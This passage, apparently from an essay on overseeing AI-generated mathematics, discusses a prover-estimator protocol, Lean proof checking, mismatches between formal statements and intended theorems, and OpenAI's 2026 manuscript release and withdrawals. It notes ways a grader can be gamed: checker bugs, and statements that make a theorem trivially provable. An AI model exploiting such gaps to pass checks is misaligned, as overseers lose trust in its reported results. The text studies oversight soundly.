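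A proof is much less stable, because one false step invalidates it. If a proof has ten subclaims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have a 10% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 10. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for an argument with d levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The estimator must be more precise to tell honest from dishonest provers when the rewards are this small, and the bound on its work grows with the square of the precision. The bound is therefore about 1,500 times as large for ρ = 10 as for ρ = 4.

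The method takes less effort than checking the complete argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. This is true when many independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but not for a chain of deductions, which is what most first-error benchmarks contain. If a true argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, so failing this condition makes the method less useful but not less safe.

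The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. It limited changes in conditional probabilities instead of changes in the overall probability of each subclaim, which invalidated the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake. The result is still theoretical, because it describes equilibria that training may not reach.

### Formal proof as the limiting case

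A proof checker avoids obfuscation by requiring a complete argument in steps so small that a program can check each one. Lean, the language behind *LeanPRM*'s labels, is the most popular such system among mathematicians, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Lean can't solve olympiad problems by itself, which makes it far less capable than a modern solver, but it can still locate the first step of a formal proof that doesn't follow. A Lean version of the math-22 solution would fail at step 2, because the cosine identity in that step is false and can't be proved.

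A proof's length makes little difference to the checker's reliability. Unless the checker has a bug, it raises no false alarms and misses no invalid steps, so the earlier formula for long solutions gives a 100% chance of locating the error at any step. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof ran to 13 million lines, far more than a person could read. The mathematician who checked it for the Xena blog didn't need to understand the proof any more deeply, but his own computer ran out of memory and he had to use a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

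A proof checker is also a much safer source of rewards than a learned grader. Training against Lean favors proofs that follow its rules, and a flawed proof can pass only if the checker itself has a bug. Lean had one such bug, described in an August 2026 post-mortem, and some people conclude that Lean proofs are weak evidence because there could be more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs some tests first.

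The remaining weakness is that Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether the statement matches what its author meant. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although it would reject any proof. An error that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

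Reading the statement can be a large task. The company Axiom recently used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false. But a working proof doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove. An overseer who relies on Lean therefore has to judge whether thousands of lines of definitions mean what they should, instead of finding the first error in a proof.

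### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI warned in the release notes that some results without Lean code "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the computer science papers on Lance Fortnow's website.

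A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. A reader who examined only the two dependent papers might have noticed a problem without finding its source. According to the Xena post, none of the three had Lean code.

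OpenAI published an explanation of the gap with each withdrawn paper and revised 14 others, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news outlet 金融界. The revisions included repaired proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions. The report's summary of OpenAI's announcement describes what the sign error broke but not who found it or how, so the case can't be counted as a success for either human or AI graders.

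The withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. All three stem from one mistake, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error in a random paper would more likely than not have been in one without Lean code. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust the formal proofs.

That trust extends only to what the code proves. The Xena post counts about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture itself. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, and some of it was apparently unfinished. The post adds that nobody had yet systematically checked whether the other formal statements match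 the papers, though its author saw no reason to expect mismatches.

Even when the Lean statement matches the paper's, the Lean proof doesn't certify the written one, because it may take a different route or silently repair a gap. Someone still needs to check whether the written argument is sound. Formalization is becoming easier. Taylor writes that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers in Lean, and offers instructions for anyone with a subscription to a frontier model. But for many other claims, such as whether a drug target is promising, nobody knows how to write a formal statement that a proof checker could settle.
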